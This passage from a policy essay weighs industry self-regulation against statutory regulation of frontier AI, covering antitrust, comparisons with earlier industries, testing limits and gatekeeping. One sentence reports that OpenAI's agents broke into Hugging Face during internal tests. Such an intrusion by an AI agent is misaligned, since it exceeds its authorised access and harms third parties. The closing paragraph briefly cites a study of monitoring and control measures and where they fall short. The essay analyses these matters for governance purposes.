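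The burden on newcomers therefore depends on who pays for the tests and where the threshold lies. Thomas's levy would help, because a company that uses less computing power would pay less. Hassabis's exemption would help more, because a company would face no tests until its models reached the frontier. But it would also let the body make entry harder, which is why Thomas would have the supervisor set the threshold.

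### Can rivals agree to be careful?

*Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust law as the main legal limit on private governance. Competitors can usually work together on test methods, but an agreement to delay new models would restrict supply, as a cartel does. Safety is a poor defence for such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that low bids would lead to dangerous work.

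On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American law generally lets competitors ask the government for regulation, even jointly, and similar speeches are weak proof of a private agreement. The subscribers will therefore probably need other evidence that the companies made one.

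Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Their caution has some historical basis, since stockbrokers who were left to regulate themselves fixed commissions for generations. But companies can learn from guidance only what the government is likely to challenge. Customers can still sue, as the subscribers did.

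The antitrust risk is greatest for Hassabis's suggestion that the body he proposes could coordinate a slowdown among developers. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for coordination on safety. Until Congress does so, he thinks the President could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that antitrust law wouldn't cover. An exception that covered only rules approved by a public supervisor would let developers agree on a minimum testing period without letting them agree on prices.

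### How AI compares with earlier industries

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and finds that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ. If a policy worked because of something AI lacks, it helps to know that before copying the policy.

The table gives the closest earlier case for each feature of AI. The features mostly support having an industry body write and run the tests and giving a statutory regulator the power to stop a model.

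| Feature of AI | Closest earlier case | Model it favours |
|---|---|---|
| About a dozen frontier developers | Nuclear operators | Industry body |
| One company's accident hurts the others, but they can also take its customers | Chemical makers | SRO |
| No reliable measure of safety | Payment card security | SRO |
| Abilities change within months | Web certificates | Industry body or SRO |
| The worst loss is more than a company could pay | Nuclear plants | Statutory regulator |
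| Some harm is irreversible | Medicines | Statutory regulator |
| Foreign and open-weight models | Card fraud that moved abroad | Statutory regulator |
| Gatekeepers profit from the firms they would exclude | Card networks | Statutory regulator |

Peer pressure should work better among a dozen AI developers than among FINRA's 3,000 firms, and a supervisor could watch each developer closely. But the nuclear operators who founded INPO mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share their methods without losing customers to one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, engineers and investors. Each developer would also have far more influence over an SRO with so few members than a typical brokerage firm has over FINRA.

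What happens to one AI developer affects the others to some extent. Pressure on OpenAI soon followed the export controls on Anthropic. But customers can switch chatbots the same day, so one company's accident may also bring its rivals business. Chemical makers had a similar mix of incentives after Bhopal, and Responsible Care's weak results on pollution suggest that AI developers would need binding rules.

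### Testing something that keeps changing

A nuclear operator can count emergency shutdowns, and an aircraft maker can estimate how often a part will fail, but the Council on Foreign Relations finds no settled science for measuring the safety of frontier AI. Models soon get top marks on a test, evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certified system may have changed since it was tested. A model could pass and still be dangerous, just as Heartland held a valid payment card security certificate while thieves were inside its network.

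An agency modelled on the FAA would have to approve or block AI products on poor evidence, which is a serious problem. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) would have no better science, but it could more quickly replace tests that turn out not to work. The need for speed doesn't rule out public authority, however, since the TSA issued compulsory rules within weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack.

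Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, so a review of finished models might have missed the problem. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told Axios that it would be better to assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. Of the four SRO designs, only Thomas's clearly covers models that a developer keeps for its own use.

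### When a mistake can't be undone

The worst AI accident could cost far more than the developer is worth, and most of the victims might not be its customers. An SRO that served only its members' interests would therefore set its standards too low, even if its staff were experts, so somebody who answers to the public has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Withdrawing a model is sometimes easier than withdrawing an aircraft. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. But developers can't recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, or a virus that someone made with a model's help. When a regulator can't correct a mistake after release, it has to act beforehand, as regulators do with medicines.

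### Models from abroad and the power to shut them out

A rule that binds American developers may move the danger elsewhere, as Britain's chip cards moved some fraud abroad. Foreign developers wouldn't vote in Thomas's SRO, but companies that offered their models to Americans would need certification. Open-weight models would have to appear on a public register, and a company that used one would have to declare, under penalty, that it hadn't weakened the safeguards. Thomas admits that this would reach businesses better than individuals.

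As Kahn points out, none of this would stop a foreign government from building a dangerous model for its own army. Altman has proposed a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would use access to frontier models and markets to make countries comply. Hatz cites the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy as a warning. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Google suggests that countries recognise one another's tests, which would require less of rival governments but would work only between countries that trust each other's examiners.

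Inside the United States, cloud companies look like the natural gatekeepers, because most developers and their customers rent computers from them. But they resemble card networks more than browser makers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI, so all three would lose money by cutting off a large developer. A law forbidding them to host uncertified models would remove that choice.

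Cloud companies also can't control all use of AI. *Beyond Training* rated 20 ways to monitor or control AI models in use and found that commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. But it found none adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself. A person who runs a small open-weight model on a home computer doesn't need a cloud company either.
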